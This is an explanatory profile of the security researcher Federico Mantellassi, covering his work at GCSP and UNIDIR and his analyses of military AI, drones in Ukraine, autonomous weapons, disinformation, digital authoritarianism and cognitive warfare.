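# Federico Mantellassi: career and research on emerging technology and international security

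## Who is Federico Mantellassi, and where has he worked?

Federico Mantellassi is a policy researcher who studies how new technologies affect war and international security. He has written mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology (tools that record or alter the activity of the brain and nervous system). He works in Geneva as a researcher in the Security and Technology Programme of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Before that, he spent more than five years at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains officials and publishes research on security.

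He trained in international relations, not in engineering or neuroscience. UNIDIR's staff profile, *Federico Mantellassi*, lists a bachelor's degree in International Studies from Leiden University in the Netherlands and a master's degree in Intelligence and International Security from King's College London. His publications are therefore policy analysis. They rely largely on other people's research for the state of a technology and examine what it means for armed forces and governments.

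Two terms describe his subject. The first is emerging technology, which Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), in *The War in Ukraine*, define as a fairly new technology that is growing fast, has an uncertain future and could be highly disruptive. (Jean-Marc Rickli was Mantellassi's superior at GCSP.) They concede that the term remains somewhat ambiguous. Experts can reasonably disagree about which technologies qualify, because uncertainty and disruptive potential are judgements about the future. In practice, UNIDIR also covers older technologies. In June 2026 it held a briefing, *Directed energy weapon developments in counter-UAS defence* (2026), on lasers and microwave weapons, which have existed for nearly six decades but have drawn new interest as a cheap defence against drones.

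The other term, dual-use, describes technology with both civilian and military uses. UNIDIR applies it to 3D printing, among other things, in its *Science and technology* (2026) listing. A printer that makes spare parts for a factory can also make parts for a gun. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher whom UNIDIR (2026) quotes, warned that 3D printing allows fast, decentralised production of weapons components and could undermine export controls. Arms control is difficult here because nobody can tell an owner's purpose from the equipment alone, and a ban would also take away the civilian benefits.

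### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

GCSP is an international foundation supported by the Swiss government. According to GCSP (2025), 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva govern it. It runs courses, hosts dialogue between governments and experts, and publishes research, including the long Geneva Papers and a series called Strategic Security Analysis. GCSP states in its papers that the views are the authors' own, so Mantellassi's work there does not represent the position of the foundation or its member states.

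He joined GCSP in 2018. According to GCSP's *Mr Federico Mantellassi*, he first helped to organise executive education (short courses for working professionals) and coordinated the annual Geneva Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, in which student teams recommend a government response to an invented cyber crisis. He later became a Research and Project Officer, working on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of living organisms). The first publication on GCSP's list is a short piece on disinformation from November 2020. He published four more within a month in the spring of 2022.

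His research post was in a unit called Global and Emerging Risks. In GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risks*, the unit distinguishes threats, where an actor has both the capability and the intention to do harm, from risks, where either is missing. It holds that states have faced mostly risks since the end of the Cold War, and that emerging technologies add to them by giving small groups and even individuals the means to have strategic effects. It recommends shifting security policy from defence towards resilience. The unit also acknowledges that risks are more subjective and more numerous than threats. This makes it hard for researchers in the field to rank the many plausible dangers.

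Mantellassi also coordinated the unit's Polymath Initiative, an effort to build a community of scientists who can explain their fields to policymakers and understand what policymakers need. One of its fellows was Ricardo Chavarriaga, a researcher on brain–machine interfaces at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. In November 2025, Chavarriaga spoke on the risks of neurotechnology at a UNIDIR conference. The programme, UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2025), lists Mantellassi as the moderator of a different panel that day. This is a small example of the intended exchange between scientists and policymakers, but little evidence that the initiative changed any policy.

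Rickli founded and directs the Polymath Initiative and also heads Global and Emerging Risks, so he was Mantellassi's superior in both parts of the job. According to GCSP's *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, he earned a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, then was an assistant professor at King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. He has represented GCSP in the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. He also co-wrote *Surrogate Warfare*, a book about how states pass some of the burden of fighting to other people, groups or machines. That idea recurs in what he and Mantellassi wrote together.

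### The move to UNIDIR

Mantellassi changed employers at some point between April 2024 and October 2025. Neither institute's biography of him gives a date, and GCSP's website is inconsistent. Its old staff page still lists him as a current officer, but that page is out of date, with no publications listed after April 2022. A newer page for GCSP's *The War in Ukraine* (2024), dated 5 April 2024, lists him as a "former" officer. The paper itself, from the same month, lists him as current staff, and GCSP could have changed the author line on the website at any time afterwards.

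He had joined UNIDIR by 27 October 2025, when he spoke at a public event as one of its researchers. Eight days later, UNIDIR published a primer on military neurotechnology by him and his colleague Edward Madziwa. The primer must have taken some time to write, so he had probably joined well before October.

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. It depends largely on voluntary contributions from governments and other donors, and its projects often have their own sponsors. Digital Watch's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2025) lists the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft as co-sponsors of the neurotechnology conference. The institute publishes reports and primers, trains diplomats, and maintains online portals on AI, cyber and space policy. According to UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*, Mantellassi's programme is meant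 to develop tools and ideas that reduce the threats to international security from digital transformation.

Mantellassi's writing changed when he moved to UNIDIR. At GCSP he could take sides in a debate, and the Ukraine paper has an explicit thesis. UNIDIR works for diplomats whose governments disagree with one another, and it presented the neurotechnology conference as a neutral space for discussion. Its neurotechnology primer is a preliminary survey of risks, challenges and opportunities. Like GCSP, UNIDIR holds individual authors responsible for the views in its publications.

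### Publications

Mantellassi wrote his early pieces alone, either to introduce a subject or to warn about it. They include three "In Focus" articles published a week apart in April 2022. He has written most of his work on warfare with others. He and Rickli were among the sixteen contributors to *The Russia-Ukraine War's Implications for Global Security* (Ahmadi, Allard and colleagues, 2022), GCSP's first broad assessment of the war in Ukraine. The two then wrote a book chapter on military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*), a brief with Gwyn Glasser on cognitive warfare (action meant to influence how an opponent reasons and decides), and the 2024 Ukraine paper. At UNIDIR he writes with colleagues. He and four of them drafted the report of the neurotechnology conference, *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (Grand-Clément, He and colleagues, 2026).

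| Date | Title | Co-authors | Publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2020 | *Only Together Can We Stop the Spread of Disinformation* | None | GCSP |
| March 2022 | *Our Digital Future* (on metaverses) | None | GCSP |
| April 2022 | *In Focus*: three articles, on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology | None | GCSP |
| August 2022 | *The Russia-Ukraine War's Implications for Global Security* | Rickli and 14 others | GCSP |
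| February 2023 | *Digital Authoritarianism* | None | GCSP |
| August 2023 | *Peace of Mind* (on cognitive warfare) | Rickli, Gwyn Glasser | GCSP |
| 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, in *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* | Rickli | Routledge |
| April 2024 | *The War in Ukraine* | Rickli | GCSP |
| November 2025 | *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* | Edward Madziwa | UNIDIR |
| April 2026 | *Innovations Dialogue 2025* | Sarah Grand-Clément, Wenting He, Edward Madziwa, Mersini Markopoulou | UNIDIR |

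The order of names is a weak clue to who led the work. Rickli is listed first on the chapter, the brief and the Ukraine paper, although Mantellassi would come first alphabetically. That probably reflects Rickli's seniority, a larger share of the work, or both. Mantellassi is listed before Madziwa on the neurotechnology primer, also out of alphabetical order, which suggests that he was the lead author. The order doesn't show which ideas were whose, and the arguments in the joint papers belong to all their authors. Rickli also edits the Geneva Papers Research Series, in which the Ukraine paper appeared.

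### The Science and Technology Watchtower

Much of Mantellassi's recent public work is part of the Science and Technology Watchtower, which UNIDIR launched on 27 October 2025 at an event alongside the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. The three-year project, funded by the European Union, runs to 2028. It aims to spot scientific and technological developments that matter for disarmament and tell diplomats about them while there is still time to respond.

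The main method is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. UNIDIR cannot do this with its own staff alone, because the relevant science ranges from gene editing to quantum computing. It therefore planned three networks of outside experts, one each for conventional arms and ammunition, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. Each network has two co-chairs and was to begin work in January 2026. Members are to exchange findings, try out monitoring methods and publish periodic assessments. The project also covers information and communications technologies, which have no network of their own.

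At the launch, Mantellassi explained in detail how the project's scanning and expert assessments would work, and he stressed the need to look for trends that cut across the separate fields, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *UNIDIR launches 'Science and Technology Watchtower' project* (2025). That emphasis makes sense because diplomats negotiate on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons in different forums, under different treaties, and the networks are divided in roughly the same way. An advance in AI could therefore matter to all of them even if it isn't the main focus of any.

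In the discussion that followed, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads Mantellassi's programme, asked the panel when in its development a technology should come to the attention of the disarmament community. Dass answered that experts should identify risks as early as possible and pass them on to policymakers. But experts know less about a technology early in its development, and Rickli and Mantellassi define uncertainty as one of the features of an emerging technology. A monitoring project that reports every faint signal will exhaust its audience's patience, but if it waits for proof, it will report too late. Jonathan Forman, a co-chair of the chemical and biological network, drew on existing monitoring bodies to advise that such a project earns credibility through continuity, clear communication and experts from many regions.

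Mantellassi has since appeared mainly as a presenter and moderator. On 24 November 2025, he chaired a panel on the implications and risks of military use at the neurotechnology conference, which was that year's Innovations Dialogue. The panelists were a professor of the law of armed conflict, a researcher from the think tank RAND Europe and a UNIDIR colleague. UNIDIR has run the Innovations Dialogue since 2019 to discuss the security implications of new technology.

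He took part in two Watchtower events in March 2026. On 11 March he moderated UNIDIR's online briefing *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), about the jamming of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, which gives engineers a reason to build machines that can choose and attack targets without that link. He had asked the project to watch for connections of this sort, in which the defence against one technology speeds up the development of another.

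On 23 March he was in Brussels for a roundtable that UNIDIR organised with the European Union Institute for Security Studies, the EU's think tank on foreign and security policy. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* (2026) lists him as introducing the Watchtower to EU policymakers and researchers, then moderating a session on how to monitor science for disarmament purposes. Someone else moderated a second session on convergence, the process by which separate technologies come to depend on and speed up one another.

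UNIDIR published the neurotechnology conference report on 2 April 2026. A junior colleague, Umman Alizada, moderated the Watchtower's June briefing on directed energy weapons. Mantellassi's appearances as a moderator show what he works on more than what he thinks, because a moderator's task is to draw out other people's views.

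## What does he think AI and drones change in war?

Mantellassi thinks AI and drones are changing how armies fight, but more slowly than many experts predicted, and that they cannot win a war by themselves. He and Rickli outlined the debate in a 2023 book chapter, then examined the war in Ukraine in their Geneva Paper of April 2024. He was already concerned about weapons that attack without human control, and the war made that concern more urgent.

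### Three camps and three roles

In the 2023 chapter, Rickli and Mantellassi call AI the defining technology of this generation. They place it in a long-running debate about "revolutions in military affairs", the large changes that come when armed forces combine new technology with new ways of organising and fighting. Strategists usually distinguish the character of war, how people fight at a given time, from its nature as a violent contest of wills.

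The chapter divides expert opinion on AI into three camps. Enthusiasts expect AI to transform the character of war at every level, and perhaps eventually its nature. Deniers think that it is too immature and unreliable for combat, and that the technical and organisational hurdles are too high. Pragmatists expect some change but not a revolution. The Ukraine paper fits the pragmatist camp, although it does not label itself that way.

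They also describe three military roles for AI. As an analytical enabler, it collects, combines and analyses data faster than human staff can. As a force multiplier, it makes weapons more autonomous, so a small force can field more of them. As a disruptor, it produces and spreads deceptive content such as deepfakes.

A later article on military AI, *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), criticises writers who discuss "AI" in general and pay little attention to how much the systems differ. The scheme's three roles partly answer this criticism, but they classify uses, and one system can have several. Rickli and Mantellassi discuss facial recognition under disruption, because Ukraine used software from the US company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers and contact their families as part of its propaganda. The same software would be an analytical enabler at a checkpoint. "Force multiplier" is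 broader still. It covers both a drone that steers itself for the last few seconds towards a target its pilot has chosen and a drone that chooses the target itself, which raises much harder legal questions.

### His view before the Ukraine paper

Mantellassi wrote about autonomous weapons on his own in GCSP's *In focus* (2022), a short introduction to the dangers of AI that mostly concerns civilian life. He writes there that growing autonomy in weapons creates "true technological surrogates on the battlefield", machines that take over part of the fighting from soldiers.

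He lists three problems with autonomous weapons: commanders may be unable to predict what they will do, nobody may be able to explain afterwards why they did it, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible. Machine learning makes all three worse, because a system that learns from experience can act in ways that nobody programmed. Biased training data could also lead a weapon to mistake civilians for combatants. Some observers fear that autonomous weapons will favour attack over defence, reward whoever strikes first and set off arms races. Mantellassi presents most of this as other people's concerns and gives no battlefield examples. He calls for stronger legal and ethical rules on AI.

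*Human-Machine Teaming in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Air Power* (2023), an article he wrote with Rickli later that year, has a more measured tone. According to GCSP's summary, AI is "slowly" entering military operations. Mantellassi and Rickli use the example of the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted jet, to argue that teamwork between human and machine matters as much as the machine's sophistication.

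### A survey of one unfinished war

The Ukraine paper surveys news reports, think-tank studies, academic articles and official statements, with 217 endnotes. Rickli and Mantellassi present no interviews or fieldwork of their own. They divide the war up to March 2024 into six phases to examine how the same technology performed as conditions changed.

| Phase | Course of the war | Conditions for new technology |
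| --- | --- | --- |
| February–April 2022 | Russia invades along four axes and fails to take Kyiv | Russian columns lack infantry support, air defence and jamming |
| April–July 2022 | Russia concentrates on the east and relies on artillery | Russian air defence and jamming improve |
| September–November 2022 | Ukraine retakes about 6,000 km² around Kharkiv, then the city of Kherson | Some Russian units are at 25% of their strength |
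| December 2022–June 2023 | The front barely moves; Russia takes Bakhmut | Both sides fight a war of attrition |
| June–December 2023 | Ukraine's second counter-offensive largely fails | Russia has deep minefields and trenches, but is vulnerable at sea |
| From December 2023 | Stalemate, then Russia regains the initiative | The two sides are roughly equal in drones |

The method is good at showing which technologies were in use and when they seemed to work, but much weaker at identifying causes. Russian tactics, Ukrainian training, Western deliveries and the technology all changed from one phase to the next, and a survey cannot separate their effects. Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Alex Karp, head of the US software company Palantir, claimed that his firm was responsible for "most of the targeting" in Ukraine, a claim the authors call difficult to verify. They also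 accept that one can generalise only so far from a single war that has not ended.

The figures are no more recent than early 2024, and several were already old by then. For example, the estimate of drone losses comes from a study of the war's first five months, and the artillery share of casualties dates from August 2023.

### The evidence for change

Drones changed reconnaissance most. Rickli and Mantellassi cite an estimate that 86% of the targets Ukrainian forces identified came from drones. This made artillery more accurate. It also made surprise difficult, because the enemy is likely to see troops gathering for an attack. Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that there is "nowhere to hide" on such a battlefield.

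Drones also gave Ukraine a cheap substitute for weapons it lacked. Russia could often fire five times as many shells, and Ukraine made up part of the difference with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. The number of Ukrainian companies making drones grew from seven before the war to as many as 200 by early 2024, and the government planned to produce a million FPV drones that year. Ukraine had no working navy, so it built explosive boats from commercial parts, including a jet-ski engine and a Starlink satellite antenna. It reportedly used these boats and missiles to destroy 40% of the tonnage of Russia's Black Sea fleet.

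The strongest example of AI as an analytical enabler is GIS Arta, a Ukrainian application that journalists compared to Uber. It takes in data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders. Once someone identifies a target, it sends the order to fire to the nearest suitable weapon. Rickli and Mantellassi report that this cut the time between a request for fire and the shot almost tenfold. Fewer guns could then do more and keep moving. They count GIS Arta as AI, but much of what they describe is fast networking and dispatch. They also report that battlefield networking was less automated than many people assumed, since soldiers still uploaded data by hand.

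There is less evidence of autonomous attack. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can reportedly find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military equipment. According to press reports from October 2023, Ukraine had used it without an operator in control when Russian jamming cut the radio link. A new version of Russia's Lancet drone reportedly had similar abilities. Rickli and Mantellassi are somewhat cautious about these reports because outsiders cannot easily tell how autonomous a weapon is. They note that a 2021 UN report of an autonomous drone attack in Libya remains disputed.

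### The evidence for limits

Rickli and Mantellassi also report high losses and uneven results alongside these gains. About 90% of drones did not survive, and the average one lasted three to six flights. The loss rate describes 2022, before the mass use of FPV drones. An army that flies a drone into a tank loses it by design, so for cheap drones, the cost of each successful strike is more informative than the loss rate.

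An FPV flight succeeded between 10% and 80% of the time, depending on the pilot's skill. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (Kunertova and Herzog, 2024) gives a similar range. New units with politically appointed commanders commonly hit their targets 10% to 15% of the time, while special forces and other expert units could reach 70% or 80%. This is only partly independent support, because Rickli and Mantellassi rely on Kunertova's earlier work for several points, including the 86% figure.

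Conventional weapons still caused most casualties, with artillery alone accounting for over 70%. At the peak of its offensive, Russia fired more than 60,000 shells a day, against at most about 7,000 from Ukraine. This is compatible with the 86% figure because drones found the targets that artillery then hit. Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that drones made artillery more valuable and did not replace it. They also quote the point that drones cannot seize and hold ground.

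Their main argument against faith in technology is Ukraine's failed counter-offensive of 2023. Ukraine had Western tanks, drones and good battlefield software, but it lost up to 20% of the equipment it committed in the first two weeks. Most of its troops had never seen combat and had received five weeks of training. They think Ukraine needed more armoured vehicles, mine-clearing equipment, personnel and training time, "not more AI". The evidence supports their view of what Ukraine lacked, but it is less informative about what better AI might have done.

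### Cyberattacks and the IT Army

Russia did not cripple Ukraine with cyberattacks, though many experts had expected it to before the invasion. Most attacks flooded websites with traffic to make them unavailable, or stole and leaked data. Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that cyberattacks rarely coerce an enemy into giving in and work better as subversion, which weakens institutions and infrastructure from within. One reason is that attacks can take too long to prepare when the battlefield changes every week. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 took 19 months and two and a half years to plan, respectively, and hackers must tailor such an operation to its target.

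Their own explanations leave room for doubt, however. Ukraine had strong defences and help from Microsoft and other companies. Russia expected a quick victory and may not have planned a serious cyber campaign, or it may have held back for fear of escalation with NATO. If Russia planned badly or restrained itself, Ukraine's experience doesn't show how much damage a well-prepared attacker could do. The finding is convincing for attacks improvised during a war, but much less so for operations prepared years in advance.

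The authors find the "IT Army of Ukraine" more interesting than the attacks themselves. Early in the war, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called on hackers and hobbyists anywhere to attack Russian targets. Up to 300,000 people joined a Telegram channel where organisers posted targets, though far fewer probably took part. Members defaced the website of the gas company Gazprom and disrupted Russian rail and flight bookings. A core team housed by the Ukrainian authorities coordinated the work.

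Rickli and Mantellassi call this a perfect example of surrogate warfare, an idea from Rickli's book with Andreas Krieg. A state that fights through others can save effort and deny responsibility. But the more distance it keeps from its surrogates, the less control it has over them, and a volunteer could provoke an escalation that the state never wanted. The volunteers also take a risk, because a civilian abroad who disrupts Russian military communications might become a lawful target, a question Rickli and Mantellassi leave open. In May 2025 Ruben Stewart, who advises the International Committee of the Red Cross on new technologies of warfare, warned more broadly that armed forces were drawing civilians, their phones and their networks into military work, which makes it harder to tell who and what may lawfully be attacked.

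### Did the early gains fade?

In the Ukraine paper, Rickli and Mantellassi's central argument is about why the same technology did so well in 2022 and much less well in 2023. They say that Ukraine made many of its gains in "permissive" conditions, when the enemy had left itself open. Their clearest case is the TB2, a large armed drone made in Turkey. In the first weeks, it destroyed Russian vehicles driving in long columns with little air defence or jamming. When the front settled and Russian defences improved, the TB2 became a slow target costing between 2 and 10 million dollars.

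With small drones, by contrast, Russia copied Ukraine's methods. In September 2023 it carried out about 200 FPV strikes to Ukraine's 400, but by early 2024 each side was carrying out about 1,000 a month. On this view, a technological lead lasts only until the enemy adapts, and the ability to adapt matters more than any particular device. Kunertova and Herzog likewise argue that drones have changed combat without "revolutionary effects", because the advantage disappears once the other side has affordable countermeasures.

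The argument is sound for Ukraine's lead over Russia but weaker as a claim about drones in general. Drones were no less important after Russia caught up, since both armies now had them and both found it harder to attack. A weapon can transform a war without helping either side win. Rickli and Mantellassi come close to saying this. They accept that a "drone revolution" is under way, of a kind scholars had not expected, and that its advantage lies in small, cheap and numerous machines. This is in tension with their statement elsewhere that the integration of emerging technologies "remains marginal" in most cases.

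The argument also risks being circular. If every success counts as proof that conditions were permissive, no evidence could refute it. Naming the conditions, such as missing air defences, partly avoids this problem because other researchers can check them separately.

Later events have undermined their ranking of weapons more than their account of adaptation. By 2025, drones were causing more casualties than artillery by most estimates, the reverse of the 2023 figure. Stewart wrote that some military drone fleets numbered in the millions, and called this "a fundamental shift" in how armed forces generate and project force. He also described continued adaptation. Jamming had in some cases increased the error of precision-guided munitions from under 20 metres to more than a kilometre, and some forces had responded by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which needs no radio signal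 to jam.

Analysts disagree about how quickly AI is changing war. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, writes that AI is "rapidly transforming" defence as armed forces speed up their investment. A handbook for commanders from the JAPCC (2026), a military centre for air power, also describes AI as already transforming war, but describes its value as supporting human decisions. Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, is closer to Rickli and Mantellassi. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* draws on the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz to warn planners against relying too heavily on algorithms and numerical measures.

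Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Rickli and Mantellassi look mainly at whether a technology decides battles, which is what someone deciding whether to scrap tanks needs to know. By that test, the change up to 2024 was modest. Stewart looks at how armies fight and whom they endanger, which is what matters for protecting civilians, and finds a great deal of change.

### The warning about autonomous weapons

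Rickli and Mantellassi make their boldest predictions about autonomy. They expect jamming to put growing pressure on militaries to make drones more autonomous, because better countermeasures require drones with more advanced electronics. This may eventually lead to swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. They conclude that in an intense war, immediate battlefield pressures outweigh the ethical pressures that restrain autonomous weapons. They expect other countries to follow quickly if Russia and Ukraine get good results from these weapons without international rules.

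Two months earlier, Mantellassi had put more weight on what holds armies back from using autonomous weapons. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) wrote that armies want autonomy because it helps machines survive jamming, speeds up operations, relieves overloaded operators and keeps soldiers out of danger. But they also wrote that AI systems are still easy to fool and prone to surprising failures, and that armies have little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. The three researchers expected humans to control these systems, or at least supervise them, for the time being.

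The two positions are compatible if ethical restraint is considered separately from practical restraint. An army under attack may set aside its moral doubts and still refuse a weapon that might hit its own troops. But the practical restraint then matters more, and it weakens as the technology improves. A desperate army may also accept an unreliable weapon sooner than an army at peace would.

Evidence from 2025 points toward the future the Ukraine paper warned about, but doesn't show that autonomous weapons have become normal. Stewart reported that some armed forces were experimenting with weapons that need no control link, though most military AI was still designed to support human decisions. He saw a danger there too, because AI can cut the time from detecting a target to striking it from minutes to seconds, which may leave the person approving the strike too little time to make a real decision.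 The Ukraine paper describes faster targeting as an analytical gain and warns only about weapons that fire by themselves, but human control can erode in both cases. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have since widened the international debate to include targeting software.

Diplomacy has moved slowly, as they predicted. They expected autonomy to keep spreading, partly because the UN expert group on autonomous weapons was having difficulties. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons, with Russia opposed. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the expert group works by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement there.

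## How does he think digital technology is used to control and influence people?

Mantellassi thinks digital technology has given governments and companies more power over people than it has given people over them. He has written about this since 2020, first on false news, then on virtual worlds and state surveillance. In 2023 he wrote about cognitive warfare with Rickli and Gwyn Glasser, a former junior researcher at GCSP. He describes the methods of control and influence convincingly, but has much less evidence of how far they change what people believe or do.

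### From false news to virtual worlds

Mantellassi published GCSP's *#OnlyTogether can we stop the spread of disinformation; democracy depends on it* (2020) two weeks after that year's US presidential election. He distinguishes misinformation, which is false, from disinformation, which people create or spread to deceive the public or make money. His main example is Donald Trump's baseless claims of election fraud, which led some voters to reject the result. He writes that lying is as old as humanity, but social media lets liars reach far more people and choose whom to reach. Platforms earn money from attention, so they favour sensational posts, and they know enough about their users to tailor content to each one.

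He proposes four remedies. Schools should teach children to judge sources and understand how news circulates online. Platforms should stop rewarding divisive posts. Governments should limit the data that platforms collect, which would make false messages harder to target. Users should think before they share. He opposes very aggressive control of platforms because it could set a precedent for censorship. His own example shows the limits of the data remedy, since Trump made his claims openly to the whole country without needing to target anyone.

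In March 2022, five months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Rickli and Mantellassi (2022) applied similar concerns in *Our Digital Future* to metaverses, immersive virtual worlds entered through headsets or other devices. These can track eye movements, gestures and physical reactions, so a company could learn what holds a person's attention and how that person responds to it, including in parts of life that had left no digital record before. Moderators would have to judge speech and body movements as well as posts, which Meta's own staff had reportedly called "practically impossible" at any meaningful scale. Governments could also use these worlds for propaganda, and whoever ran the infrastructure could alter what users saw.

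Rickli and Mantellassi wanted developers to build in safeguards before society relied on the technology. Their larger fears, such as people losing faith in the state, depend on people spending much of their lives in metaverses. They acknowledged that no unified metaverse existed yet and that companies might be overselling the idea. The privacy concern is stronger because it applies to any headset with these sensors, even if few people wear one.

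### Digital authoritarianism

Mantellassi turned to governments in GCSP's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023). He loosely defines digital authoritarianism as states' use of digital technology for surveillance, repression and social control, and to strengthen their rule in other ways. He argues that after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2011, governments learned to use the internet against their citizens. Many people had expected the internet to spread democracy, because citizens could share information and organise without the state's permission, and the uprisings had seemed to prove them right.

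Facial recognition and software that combines many sources of data let a state watch a whole population and still single out particular people. Because so much political life now takes place online, a government can also suppress opposition by censoring posts, promoting its own account of events or shutting down the internet. Mantellassi considers Russia and China especially skilled at this. He describes China's "social credit system" as smaller versions in some cities, rather than the single high-tech system covering the whole country that many people believe it to be. He takes these local schemes as proof both that the state wants such tools and that they work, but their existence supports only the claim that the state wants them.

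The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund of the United States, argues that digital control will eventually make these regimes more vulnerable. It says authoritarian leaders adopt such control out of insecurity, because the free flow of ideas threatens them, yet they need information technology for economic growth and for running the state. An internet shutdown, for example, stops commerce as well as protest. The political scientist Martina Lucaccini found that autocracies tend to repress beyond their own technical capacity, so they resort to blunt methods such as shutdowns or rely on outside suppliers. Mantellassi does not discuss these weaknesses. They don't refute him, since surveillance can help a ruler survive protests now and still leave the state fragile in the long run. The Alliance's prediction is also hard to test because it has no date.

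His other main claim is that democracies can misuse the same tools. France, Germany, Japan and the United States sell and use surveillance technology. He mentions disputes over COVID-19 tracing apps and British police use of facial recognition, as well as the US surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He accepts that surveillance can be lawful, but worries that cheap, constant and automated data collection makes abuse more likely, especially where the law has not kept up with the technology.

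These examples show weak safeguards more than authoritarian rule, and Mantellassi notes that the United States did not use its programmes for social control. Part of the problem is that researchers often use the term "digital authoritarianism" without a clear definition and apply it to very different things, as Roberts and Oosterom found in their literature review, *Digital authoritarianism*. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in their handbook chapter *Digital Authoritarianism*, define it by its aims, which are to win support for the incumbent, weaken existing opposition or prevent future opposition. By that definition, a tracing app would count only if a government used it for one of those purposes.

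Newer research supports his warning about democracies, mainly for those with illiberal leaders. *Digital Authoritarianism* (Lucaccini, 2025) compared digital repression across countries and over time. It found that democracies had more capacity for repression than autocracies but generally held back, while those under illiberal leaders behaved much as autocracies did. This suggests that the danger depends more on who governs than on what equipment the state has, and it strengthens the case for passing legal limits before such a leader takes office.

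Lucaccini has also studied how governments use digital tools against critics who live abroad, which Mantellassi does not cover. Governments can frighten these critics without controlling the internet in the countries where they live. In *The Digital Expansion of Transnational Repression*, Lucaccini (2025) found that this repression is often subtle and nonviolent but still very effective at silencing dissent.

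Mantellassi's remedies in the 2023 paper are general. He wants security policy to prioritize protecting the information environment and governments to make technology serve democratic values. The 2020 article is more practical. He doesn't propose limits on the export of surveillance technology in either piece, although he holds democracies partly responsible for selling it.

### From subversion to cognitive warfare

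*Peace of Mind* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser, 2023) starts with subversion, the covert use of an opponent's own institutions and social divisions against it. Subversion used to be expensive and often achieved little. A state had to train and place agents, coordinate them over a long period, reach a large audience and understand the people it wanted to influence.

They argue that AI removes much of this difficulty. Software can profile a whole population, write different messages for different people and coordinate networks of fake accounts. A chatbot could identify which topics and times of day make a user easiest to influence, then adjust its approach during the conversation. Social media provides the audience and the data. They expect devices that record or alter brain activity to make manipulation more direct.

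They define cognitive warfare as any subversion operation that aims to affect how people understand and decide, in pursuit of strategic objectives. Information warfare, by contrast, aims to control the flow of information. A state practises information warfare when it jams an enemy's broadcasts, and cognitive warfare when it works out what each group in a country fears and sends that group the messages most likely to provoke it.

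They never explicitly separate cognitive warfare from propaganda. Their use of "subversion" implies a difference, since subversion is covert and propaganda can be open. But they also count Islamic State's recruitment campaigns as cognitive warfare, though the group published much of its material openly. They quote a stricter test from two scholars of Chinese disinformation in Taiwan, who say that only cognitive warfare is dedicated to "brain control" through weaponised neuroscience. Their own leading example doesn't meet this test, because Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake social media accounts in the 2016 US election, not neuroscience.

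The evidence from 2016 is also weaker than it looks. Rickli and colleagues report more than 263.5 million engagements with the agency's posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that figure measures how often people reacted to the posts, and those who shared a post may already have agreed with it. The three researchers concede that the effects are hard to quantify and that such tactics have had mixed results. Mantellassi was less cautious six months earlier, when he wrote that 2016 had put the power of disinformation to influence elections on full display.

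### Is it a new kind of war?

Some critics think cognitive warfare is an old practice with a new name. Nilsson, Haga and Hellström (2026), in *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*, reviewed 52 publications for the Swedish Defence Research Agency and found broad assumptions and limited scientific rigour. They suggest the concept may repackage long-standing practices but may also draw useful attention to forms of conflict that governments have neglected. An American thesis had already used the name in 1996.

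*Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) traces the practice back through Cold War broadcasting to Second World War propaganda. Britain's Political Warfare Executive, for example, ran covert operations against Axis soldiers and civilians that seem to fit the GCSP definition. The study does find that data and AI allow a new scale, speed and degree of personalisation. Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser say much the same and accept that subversion itself is old, so this history counts against their label more than their argument.

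The stronger objection is that the label is too broad. In Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026), the behavioural researcher Alessia Dorigoni argues that it groups together operations that work in different ways and need different defences. Flooding an office with contradictory reports slows its decisions even if nobody believes them, whereas a false story that confirms an existing prejudice works because people believe it. Faster verification would help the office but might not reduce the prejudice.

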